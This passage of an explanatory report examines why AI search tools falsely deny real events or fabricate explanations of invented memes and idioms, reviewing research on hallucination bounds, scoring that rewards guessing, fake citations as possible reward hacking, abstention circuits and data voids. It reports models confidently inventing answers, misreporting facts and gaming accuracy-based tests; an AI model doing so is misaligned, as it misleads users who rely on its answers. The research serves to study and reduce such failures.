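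They also agree with the philosopher Axel Gelfert that evidence must spread beyond whoever first has it. For a search to find a meme, someone must write about it on a public page, a crawler must fetch the page, a query must match the page, and the model must recognize the page as relevant. If each step succeeds 90% of the time given that the previous ones succeeded, the search finds an existing meme only 66% of the time. A meme that was 90% likely to exist before the search is then still 76% likely to exist after the search finds nothing.

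### When a tool should deny

A tool should still sometimes say that something does not exist. Hoaxes are probably common among the surprising claims that people ask about, and a tool that never denied anything could not debunk them. For example, Grok wrongly named a retired banker as the suspect in Charlie Kirk's killing. A tool asked whether he was the suspect should clearly say "no" rather than say the evidence is incomplete.

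How certain a tool should be before denying that something exists depends on how much harm a false denial would do compared with failing to debunk a hoax. If a false denial does 19 times as much harm, a denial is worthwhile only when the probability that the thing exists is below 5%, the threshold used earlier. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. An empty search would then justify denying a supposedly famous meme, which has a 31% probability of existing after such a search, but not a meme from yesterday.

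AI search tools are most justified in denying a claim when it was unlikely to begin with and would have left obvious traces if true. Goldberg gives the example that if he has not heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed, it probably has not. Suppose someone sees an odd video and asks a search tool whether the tower has collapsed, and we generously set the prior probability at 1%. If a search would find reports of a real collapse 99% of the time, the probability falls to about 1 in 10,000 when the search finds none. Answering "I could not find any reports" would be true but more cautious than necessary.

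Tools can also debunk many hoaxes without relying on a failed search. A page showing that the tower is open to visitors this afternoon contradicts the claim directly, as does a fact check that traces the video to a film. Such evidence is harder to find for memes because, although a site may explain that a quotation is fake, nobody publishes a list of jokes that have never existed.

Fallacy Files' *Appeal to Ignorance* gives another argument for denial, based on the burden of proof. If someone claims without evidence that the president is a shape-shifting reptilian alien, it is reasonable to conclude that he probably is not. In the formula, the prior is so low that recall hardly matters. The argument works well for claims this improbable, but a less extreme claim can be unlikely and still be true. With a prior of 10% and a recall of 0.3, an empty search lowers the probability only to 7%, so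 nearly all the doubt comes from the prior.

Judging by ChatGPT's training data, US forces were unlikely to capture Maduro, a sitting president. A prior of 1% would have seemed reasonable, and without a search it would have stayed there, easily low enough to deny the claim. A proper search would have corrected the answer within seconds. There is therefore good reason to search before denying an improbable claim about a major event, since a search is very likely to find reports of it if the claim is true.

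## Why does a model answer instead of saying it does not know?

When a search for a new meme finds nothing, the safest reply is to say so. Models often answer anyway, even when the user gives them the option not to. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

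Kalai (who works at OpenAI), Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because of how companies train and test them. They define a hallucination as a plausible false statement, so the term covers both false denials and fabrications. In April 2026 they published a revised version with new experiments in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

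### Facts that appear only once

Hallucinations begin in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so the model can get them right in sentences it has never seen. But it can't use patterns to work out a person's birthday if the training data omits it. The model still has to pick a date when it continues the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on".

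How often this happens depends on how many facts the data omits. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this from the data. The share of observations that appear exactly once is roughly the probability that the next observation will be new. If you read 1,000 random posts about memes, and 200 of them discuss a meme that no other post mentions, the chance that the next post discusses a meme you haven't seen is about 20%.

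Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to set a lower bound on a pretrained model's error rate. The later papers extended the result to cover questions and "I don't know" replies. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of birthdays that appear once indicates how many others are missing from the training data. The model may have memorized the ones that appear once, so they are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

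The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, subtracts three terms:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears in no other example, *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and *N* is the number of training examples. If *s* is 20% and *N* is 100 million, the second and third terms come to about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, which leaves a floor of 18% on the error rate when *δ* is zero. The floor can't be much higher, because Kalai and colleagues also prove that some model with *δ* at zero would have an error rate of no more than about 20.1%.

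The last term, *δ*, measures poor calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days she gives a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes a model toward calibration, because a model that gave a whole group of texts too much probability could predict better by lowering that probability. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated, since the training data is full of answers. The floor therefore applies to models that are good at predicting text, and later training can bring a model's error rate below it.

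A more general theorem explains why writing correct text is harder than recognizing it. Take a mixture of texts, half of them valid and half random errors. Use the model as a judge that accepts any text to which it gives a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. If *V* is the number of valid texts, then:

error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − *V*/*E* − *δ*

When the judge wrongly accepts an error, the factor of two arises because the model gives that text a probability above 1/*E*, while the mixture contains it with probability only 1/(2*E*). The model therefore writes the error at least twice as often as it appears in the mixture. The judge may also wrongly reject valid texts. A calibrated model still writes low-probability text about as often as its training data contains it, and most of the low-probability text it writes is wrong because errors far outnumber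 valid texts.

Experiments broadly support the floor. In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that hallucination rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts seen once, starting from about 0%. They also deliberately made models less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. This halved hallucination in some cases, as the theory would predict.

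This matters for obscure content because training data repeats obscure facts least. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since the data repeats them constantly. Kalai and colleagues give obituaries and the notes of town meetings as typical sources of facts that appear only once, and a joke explained in a single forum thread is similar. The floor is also an average over questions that resemble the training data, so someone who asks mainly about little-known memes should expect more errors than that.

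The floor doesn't account for every hallucination. Books and articles usually appear in many places, so few of them should be once-seen facts, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, companies train the model to give useful replies, a stage called post-training. This stage reduces hallucinations and could teach a model to say that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess might score a point, so a model that maximizes its score should never abstain. Students also guess in exams that don't penalize wrong answers.

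In 2025, Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that may contain hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" could score below a partly invented answer. The graders in the BBC audit also gave no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's December 2025 guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but a test that counts only correct answers scores no answer and a wrong answer the same.

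Two small OpenAI models, the older o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, show the effect clearly on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues ran the test twice, first without mentioning the scoring and then telling the models that only correct answers would count.

| Instruction | Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring not mentioned | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
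| Scoring not mentioned | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Only correct answers count | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Only correct answers count | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the first round, o4-mini would rank above GPT-5-mini on an accuracy leaderboard, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scored lower because it withheld answers. When the researchers told it to guess, it answered another 61.7% of the questions and got about nine in ten of them wrong. It had been right to abstain on most of them, but abstaining earns no credit when models are scored by accuracy.

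### What a wrong answer should cost

Kalai and colleagues recommend an old remedy, which is to take points away for wrong answers. Choose a threshold *t*, the confidence that a model should have before it answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its average score is:

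*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty as 2, which is a misprint.) A guess with a 30% chance of being right then scores an average of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so the model should abstain. The table shows the average score for other guesses.

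| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty (*t* = 0) | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The same calculation applies to denials. In the example of a meme that supposedly appeared yesterday, an empty search left an 86% probability that the meme was real, so a flat denial had a 14% chance of being right. On a test without penalties, that denial would score 0.14 points on average and an honest "I found nothing" would score zero. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, the denial would average −2.44. Without penalties, explaining the meme would score better than denying it only if the guess at its meaning had a better than 14% chance of being right. A model that has no idea what a phrase means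 may therefore score best on such a test by denying that the meme exists.

Web search doesn't remove this incentive. Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

### Telling the model how it will be scored

If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, the question gives the model no indication of how cautious to be. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring in the question itself. In February 2026 they tried it on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, to see whether a test would give a company reason to adopt a simple check against hallucination. In this check, the model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree.

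At first, the questions did not include the scoring. The table gives the results, with the shares of wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct without the check | Correct with the check | Wrong without the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

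The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. A company that competed on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out.

With an open rubric, the check raised the score of every model at every penalty. The result for the version with no penalty needs a caveat, because the researchers replaced the check there with one that picked the better of the two answers and never abstained. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough, and knowing the penalty did not make them good at judging when they were about to make a mistake. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by replying "I don't know" to every question.

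Open rubrics also differ from ordinary use, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who asks a chatbot about a meme doesn't state a penalty for a wrong answer, so the model has to infer how much a mistake would matter. A test with stated penalties doesn't measure whether it can do that.

### Do the incentives cause the guessing?

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing maximizes the score on most tests. They don't show that this is why models guess, which would require training similar models under different scoring rules and comparing them. Three of the four researchers work or worked at OpenAI, and they place much of the responsibility on benchmarks that the whole field shares. A company can also reward a model during training for saying it doesn't know, regardless of how leaderboards score that answer.

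Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the incentive explanation on invented references. The idea is that a made-up citation looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't check it, so training on people's preferences could reward both. Naboulsi wrote 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine, and divided them equally between three kinds of source:

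- well-known works, which a competent model should be able to cite
- obscure but real works, which a model has probably not memorized
- works that do not exist, so that any citation must be invented

Naboulsi tested open-weight models with 8–72 billion parameters, using versions saved at several stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations also raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained models, but not in most of the pretrained ones. This effect was 47.8 percentage points larger in post-trained models than in pretrained ones across the first twelve versions tested, and 41.5 points larger after Naboulsi added three more versions. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

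These results fit the incentive explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so they supply sources when asked. Naboulsi had registered a prediction that could help separate the two. If models invent citations because training rewards it, post-training should increase fabrication most where the incentive to invent is strongest. The experiment did not find this pattern. It had only an 83% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, even with all fifteen versions, so this result counts against the incentive explanation without refuting it. Naboulsi's own verdict is "possibly, but not proven".

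Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Incentives or Ontology?*, arguing that hallucination results from the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, rather than from incentives. A transformer generates text one word at a time, and in their view it has no way to withhold output. It learns which words occur together, so where its training data is thin it produces words that fit the context, whether or not they are true. They conclude that better scoring can change the style of the errors but can't remove their cause.

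Ackermann and Emanuilov's description of thin data resembles Kalai and colleagues' account of once-seen facts, but their conclusion doesn't follow. A transformer can produce "I don't know" like any other string of words. They accept that a model can learn to abstain as a pattern, but say it can't tell when abstaining is appropriate. GPT-5-mini's results suggest that a model can tell to some extent, since most of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". Kalai and colleagues give an extreme example of a system that would never hallucinate but would be of little use. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise says that it doesn't know.

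Ackermann and Emanuilov's remedy, the "Licensing Oracle," is similar to that example. It is a separate program that checks each factual claim against a structured database and makes the model abstain if the claim fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests. Without a database of this week's memes, such a program would have to abstain on nearly all of them.

### Familiar names

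In 2025, Anthropic described one mechanism in Claude that determines whether it answers a question. By default, the model declines to answer. Features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to particular kinds of input, can switch this refusal off when the input contains a familiar name.

This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but knows little about it. For example, the training data might contain a streamer's username in hundreds of lists but never describe the person. The name could then be familiar enough to switch off the refusal, and the model would have to answer without any facts about the streamer.

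Models may be particularly prone to answering questions about memes they don't know. In "What is the meme about X that started this week?", X may be a celebrity the model knows well, while the meme is new. If refusal depends on whether the model recognizes the name, the model may answer even though it doesn't know the meme. Nobody appears to have tested this with memes.

### Inside the decision to answer

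Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision more systematically. They note that earlier work had found signs inside models that a question was unanswerable, but had not explained why the models answered anyway. They tested ten models with 3–14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks:

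- KUQ contains open-domain questions that have no definite answer.
- SQuAD 2.0 supplies a passage to read, which may look relevant without containing the answer.
- MuSiQue asks questions that require several documents, and leaves out a necessary one to make a question unanswerable.

The last two resemble a search that returns pages about the right subject but misses the one that matters.

Before a model writes its first word, it scores every possible word or word fragment. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among openings that lead to an abstention, such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and subtracted it from the highest score among all other openings. They call the result the commit-abstain margin. A margin of zero or above means the model leans toward answering, and a negative margin means it leans toward abstaining. The sign matched what the model went on to do in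 97.6% of cases on average.

The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. This contradicts Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that nothing inside a transformer indicates when it should abstain. But the margin favored answering on 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the larger Qwen model to 41% for the smaller Gemma.

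To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each of the model's components, which are the attention heads and the blocks that process each word's information separately. Closing a gate turns off its component. The researchers left the model unchanged and trained only the gates, to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. In one run they also pushed every gate to open, and in another they pushed every gate to close. Gates on components that didn't matter moved in the direction they were pushed. The few components whose gates resisted make up what the researchers call the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contained 2.0–11.8% of a model's components (median 5.2%).

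The components that favor answering tend to come earlier than those that favor abstaining. In every model, the first 60–70% of the layers contained more than twice as many of them, and the numbers evened out only near the end. Over the first 80% of the layers, the margin in favor of answering grew both when a model correctly abstained and when it wrongly answered. It then fell sharply when the model abstained but kept rising for a while when it answered. When a model wrongly answers, there is often still a push toward abstaining, but it comes too late and is too weak to reverse the decision.

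The researchers tested this by strengthening components. At up to three times their normal strength, the components that favor abstaining cut wrongly answered questions from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised unnecessary abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. The components that favor answering had the opposite effect. At ten times normal strength and above, the answering components almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but the abstaining components still left many wrongly answered questions, even at 1,000 times.

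Removing the abstaining components made models answer more, as expected. But removing the answering components also made them answer more, and made them much worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The answering components seem to carry much of the information about whether an answer is possible, in addition to favoring answers, so weakening them would be a poor way to make a model more cautious.

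### A better decision from the same signals

Nguyen and colleagues then used the circuit to decide whether the model should answer. They trained a small neural network to estimate from the contributions of the circuit's components whether the question was answerable. If the estimate fell below a threshold, the model abstained. This policy made the right choice in 81.4% of cases on average, 12.2 percentage points more than the models' own margins. Since the policy uses only the model's internal activity, that activity evidently contained information about answerability that the models did not use in their own decisions.

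Most of the gain came from fewer unnecessary abstentions, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. If half of the questions were unanswerable, as the published figures imply, the policy still answered about 24.5% of those, down from 29.6%. A stricter threshold would presumably lower that share but lead to more abstentions. These results are better evidence that small models abstain on the wrong questions than that guessing is easy to prevent.

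Accuracy also rose on two benchmarks that the policy had not seen in training, though by a smaller average of 6.9 points. This comparison included two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters. A rival method called HaMI, which uses much more of the model's internal activity, came within about two points of the policy on the original benchmarks, so the exact circuit may matter less than using internal signals at all.

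### A denial is an answer

Nguyen and colleagues count any opening that doesn't lead to an abstention as a commitment, including "No", "Yes" and "In fact". By this definition, ChatGPT's "That didn't happen" about Maduro is as much an answer as an invented explanation of a meme. A false denial is a definite claim about the world, though it can look like excessive caution because the model refuses to accept something. A cautious model would have said that it couldn't confirm the event.

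False denials and fabrications may therefore share a cause: the model tends to answer, and the signals for abstaining are too weak to stop it. The study doesn't test this directly, since it doesn't separate denials from other answers. It also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as denying that a meme exists when the search results describe it. The problem there is how the model used its evidence, and more abstention would only replace a false statement with a missed answer.

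None of the ten models had web search, and all were far smaller than the ones behind the main AI search tools. Nguyen and colleagues cite evaluations in which frontier models also failed to abstain reliably, and in which neither greater size nor longer reasoning reliably fixed this. It is unknown whether those models fail for the same internal reason. A search tool also decides whether to answer after reading a list of results, which can make a model less likely to abstain even when none of the results answers the question.

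## Why do the same tools explain things that never existed?

In April 2025, people discovered that they could type a made-up saying into Google, add the word "meaning", and get an explanation from an AI Overview. The best-known example was "You can't lick a badger twice". According to Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*, the overview explained that this means you can't trick the same person twice.

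Engadget then invented several sayings of its own. The overview explained "You can't golf without a fish" as a riddle or play on words about needing the right equipment, and added that a golf ball "might be seen as a 'fish' due to its shape". It explained "Rope won't pull a dead fish" as meaning that force alone can't achieve some things.

Anyone who hears the badger phrase for the first time can work out a plausible meaning, and a tool could reasonably offer one as a guess. The overviews instead presented the phrases as established sayings. *Hallucinated proverbs* (Zwicky, 2025) quotes a WIRED report that they would also explain how a phrase "was derived". Any such history is fabricated if the user has just made up the phrase.

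The searches behind these answers returned pages, but not relevant ones. The software developer Willison searched for "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" and got a detailed explanation with two links. One led to a page about Hurricane Milton as a possible "black swan" event, and the other to a 2014 article titled "Coping with Black Swans". Both pages shared words with the query but had nothing to do with the saying. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) reports that, in a similar test, the results page displayed a notice that Google had found no results for the exact phrase. It isn't known whether the model that wrote the overview received that notice.

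Google told Android Authority that for "nonsensical or 'false premise' searches" its systems look for the most relevant results in "the limited web content available" and sometimes show an overview to provide context. This explains why the search found no page about the badger phrase, but not why the model then described the phrase as a saying.

Models can also get real sayings wrong. In tests for *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a benchmark of Persian idioms and proverbs, models sometimes changed one word of a well-known proverb. Saadi wrote that a teacher's strictness is better than a father's love, and one model replaced "strictness" with "beating". The altered version sounds as much like a proverb as the original, so fluency is a poor guide to whether a saying exists.

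### Data voids

Google also blamed "data voids", a term Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined in 2018. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies the term to search terms for which the available relevant information is limited, nonexistent or deeply problematic. A search for "basketball" returns plenty of good pages, and a random string of letters usually returns nothing. Many rare queries fall between these extremes, and a search engine answers them with whatever weak matches it has.

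One of their examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Google and Bing both reported tens of thousands of results, but most of the first page came from weather, property and directory sites that automatically create a page for every town. With so little competition, anyone who published a new page about the town could easily get it onto the first page of results. Most people look no further, since fewer than 3% of Bing queries led to a second page.

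News can suddenly lead many people to search in a data void. Almost nobody searched for Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town, until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit had worked to link the town and the gunman's name with "Antifa", knowing that few good pages would compete with theirs. *Newsweek* then ran a headline attributing the claim to far-right media, but search results cut off the attribution and showed only the claim that Antifa was responsible. A new meme can create a similar void because people start searching for it before anyone has written a good explanation, although people usually have less reason to plant a false one.

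AI summaries make data voids harder to notice. A person who sees ten links about hurricanes and black swans can tell that none of them explains the saying, but a summary turns the same links into a confident-sounding explanation. In May 2024, Google (2024) explained that an overview had answered "How many rocks should I eat?" by drawing on a satirical article, which a geological software company had republished on its website. Hardly anyone had written seriously about the question, so the satirical article was one of the few pages available. Google said it had improved its detection of nonsensical queries. Eleven months later, after the invented idioms spread, it announced further changes to keep overviews from appearing in data voids.

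People can also fill a void deliberately. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports an FBI case against an Oregon man who, with a partner, allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. The FBI says AI Overviews supported his false identity. In such a case, the tool may be summarizing its sources accurately, so checking the answer against its links would not expose the error.

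Golebiewski and boyd argue that removing bad pages doesn't solve the problem, since new ones can take their place, and that someone has to publish good pages instead. Journalists have done this for the badger phrase. A search can now find articles that identify it as invented, so a correct answer about it is weak evidence of how the tool would handle a newly invented phrase. The phrase has also become a minor meme, so a tool would now be wrong to deny that it exists.

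### When the question assumes that the thing exists

The word "meaning" in the idiom searches implied that there was one to find. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested how much such wording matters. They wrote a program that created 62,411 nonexistent terms and names from pieces of real ones. For example, it blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then replaced a word in "nuclear chemistry" to get "entermolecule chemistry". Others include the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" and the "Delta Air train crash". The program discarded anything that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Some real terms and names probably remained, but removing the 4.6% that a later web search flagged as real didn't change the findings.

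Jung and Gonen asked 23 models, without web search, about all or some of these invented terms. Some questions asked whether the thing existed, while others assumed that it did and asked what it meant, when it began or where it happened. Another model judged whether each reply abstained, and any reply that didn't counted as a hallucination. The table shows the share of replies that were hallucinations for a sample of the terms.

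| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% |

When asked directly, gpt-oss-20b accepted only about one in 25 invented terms as real, but when asked what the terms meant, it explained more than half of them, even though its knowledge hadn't changed. Newer models weren't clearly better, since Gemini 3.6 Flash explained more invented terms than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Larger models weren't always better either. In the Qwen 3 family, the 32-billion-parameter model hallucinated more than the 14-billion one on every type of question.

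The low rates in the first column don't prove that the models recognized what was real. A model that answered "no" to every question about existence would score 0% there, and would also deny every real term.

Even a reply that abstains can contain an invention. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining replies and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. In 11 of those 23, or 17% of all 64, something was false or nonexistent. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, a Mistral model replied that it was not a widely known aviation incident, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles International Airport on November 1, 2017. Jung and Gonen marked this as a hallucination. A test that checks only whether a reply expresses doubt would count it as a success. The sample is small, but the same pattern could affect searches for memes, because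 a tool that can't find one may suggest another that the user "might be thinking of".

### What current products do

Google's overviews no longer explain everything. The "typo" reply that Schwartz recorded in October 2026 is a sensible response to random letters, though not to new slang. But it appeared on a page with no search results, so Google's restrictions evidently don't stop overviews from appearing in every data void. There seems to be no published retest of how often current overviews explain newly invented idioms.

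Jung and Gonen noticed that recent versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often search the web first and then abstain on nonexistent concepts, probably because the search returns no matches. They give no figures for this. They warn that searching first may not help with rare terms, since the model might find a few pages and still invent the rest. It could also lead tools to abstain too often in languages other than English, where a search may find too little about real things.

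### How search affects abstention

An empty search may help a model abstain, but most searches return something. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, by researchers at Apple and Duke University, tested the effect on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions asked about things nobody knows yet, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others contained a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out something essential ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). The researchers paired the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and subject, so that models couldn't easily tell the two groups apart by style.

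Nine models answered questions with and without search. The search tool used an August 2025 copy of Wikipedia, and models could run up to ten searches per question. On unanswerable questions, a reply counted as correct if it withheld a direct answer, such as by expressing uncertainty or pointing out the problem. Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the rate of correct replies to unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%.

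One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of that fall. Its abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the average for the other eight models fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. Search did slight harm for most models, but the larger problem was that they answered about half of the unanswerable questions with or without search.

More searching made at least one model, o4-mini, worse at abstaining. As the researchers raised its maximum number of search rounds from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions peaked at about seven rounds, but its abstention rate kept falling. Across six models, correct abstention averaged 50.2% with the Wikipedia copy and 46.5% with live web search, perhaps because the wider web has more pages that seem to support an answer.

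The researchers then used a language model to classify the retrieved documents. When every document seemed to support an answer to an unanswerable question, the six models abstained only 16–20% of the time. When every document indicated that the question had no answer, for example by stating that something was unknown or contradicting the premise, they abstained 89–99% of the time. But hardly anyone publishes pages about jokes or sayings that don't exist, and documents indicating that a question had no answer made up only 13–22% of those retrieved for unanswerable questions.

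That comparison may exaggerate the effect of the documents, because questions that bring up such pages may also be more obviously unanswerable. The researchers tested the effect more directly by adding artificial documents to the Wikipedia copy. They added ten for each question, each indicating that the answer was missing. They also tried three changes to the instructions. The table shows the averages for six models.

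| Change | Correct on answerable questions | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Tell the model that it may abstain | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| Show it examples of good abstentions | 69.6% | 63.4% |
| Have it first judge whether the question has an answer | 69.9% | 61.5% |
| Add documents saying that the answer is missing | 70.9% | 53.8% |

The added documents helped only a little. The researchers suggest that the documents may have ranked too low for the search to return them, or that other pages may have outnumbered them. The instructions worked better, but models given them still answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

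With the examples, models abstained correctly on 13.2 more of every 100 unanswerable questions and gave 1.8 fewer correct answers per 100 answerable ones. Whether that is a net gain depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable, which was half in the test. If fewer than 12% of users' questions were unanswerable, the models would lose more correct answers than they gained in correct abstentions. Someone who considers a fabrication worse than a missed answer might still accept this.

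The effect also varied between models. Telling Llama 3.3 70B that it could abstain lowered its score on answerable questions by 5.5 percentage points. Showing examples to Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model, lowered its score on those questions by only 0.3 points and raised its correct abstentions by 17 points. An instruction that works well in one tool may make another too cautious.

None of these tests measured false denials. When a model stopped answering a question correctly, it may have abstained, given a wrong answer or denied the premise. The answerable questions came largely from standard question sets, so the results don't show how the same instructions would affect answers about obscure memes.

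### Real events with a false detail

A question can also combine something real with something false. Suzgun and colleagues tested this in their audit of commercial chatbots by altering BBC questions about the US and Canada over four days. One altered question asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article gave a figure of 53% but attributed it to the Center for Progressive Reform. Four chatbots with web search each answered 100 such questions and could abstain by choosing a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer".

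The four scored 88–96% on ordinary questions. The table shows their scores on the altered questions and how often they explicitly flagged or corrected the false detail.

| Chatbot | Correct final answer | Flagged the false detail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

Flagging a false detail did not always lead to the right answer. Claude flagged the false detail in 78 questions but answered only 46 correctly, so at least 32 times it flagged the error and still chose a wrong answer. At least 11 times, Grok chose the right answer without flagging the error. Suzgun and colleagues explain that Grok's search often found the correct information even when Grok hadn't detected the error, while Claude often detected it but then failed to find the correct alternative or chose the wrong option anyway.

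The test's format may explain part of the gap. In the Project 2025 example, the right choice appears to be "Insufficient information to answer", because the article gives no figure from the Heritage Foundation. A chatbot could choose that option only because it found no matching source, without detecting the error in the question. Another could detect the misattribution and still choose 53%, because the number itself was right. In ordinary conversation, the second chatbot could correct the attribution, which would be more useful than abstaining. Claude's score may therefore understate how helpful its replies would be outside the test.

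This can't explain why GPT-5 accepted the false detail in 64 of the 100 questions. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that chatbots tend to take the user's version of events as fact and look for information that fits it. A tool may do the same when asked for the meaning of an invented idiom. The test was small, in English only, and deliberately misleading, so the scores don't indicate how often chatbots fail on everyday questions. They do show that a chatbot can score well on accurate questions and still often accept false details in others.

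### The trade-off between denial and fabrication

A company could reduce fabrication by making its tool less likely to accept unfamiliar things, but the tool might then deny more real ones. Jung and Gonen found signs of this when they also asked models about real terms and names. The three models that abstained most on invented concepts, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones.

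Rare things pose a greater problem than common ones. Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained from answering questions about invented concepts and about real ones that appeared at most 15 times in the study's document collection. Across models and question types, the two rates had a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.31 between invented and common concepts. This suggests that making a model more skeptical of invented memes will often make it more skeptical of obscure real ones too. Models may still be able to tell some rare things from invented ones, since two rates can move together without being equal.

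Suppose a test has 100 questions, half about real but obscure memes and half about invented ones. The search finds a page for 30% of the real memes and never finds one for an invented meme. Three tools use this search and correctly describe any meme they find. They differ only in what they do when the search finds nothing:

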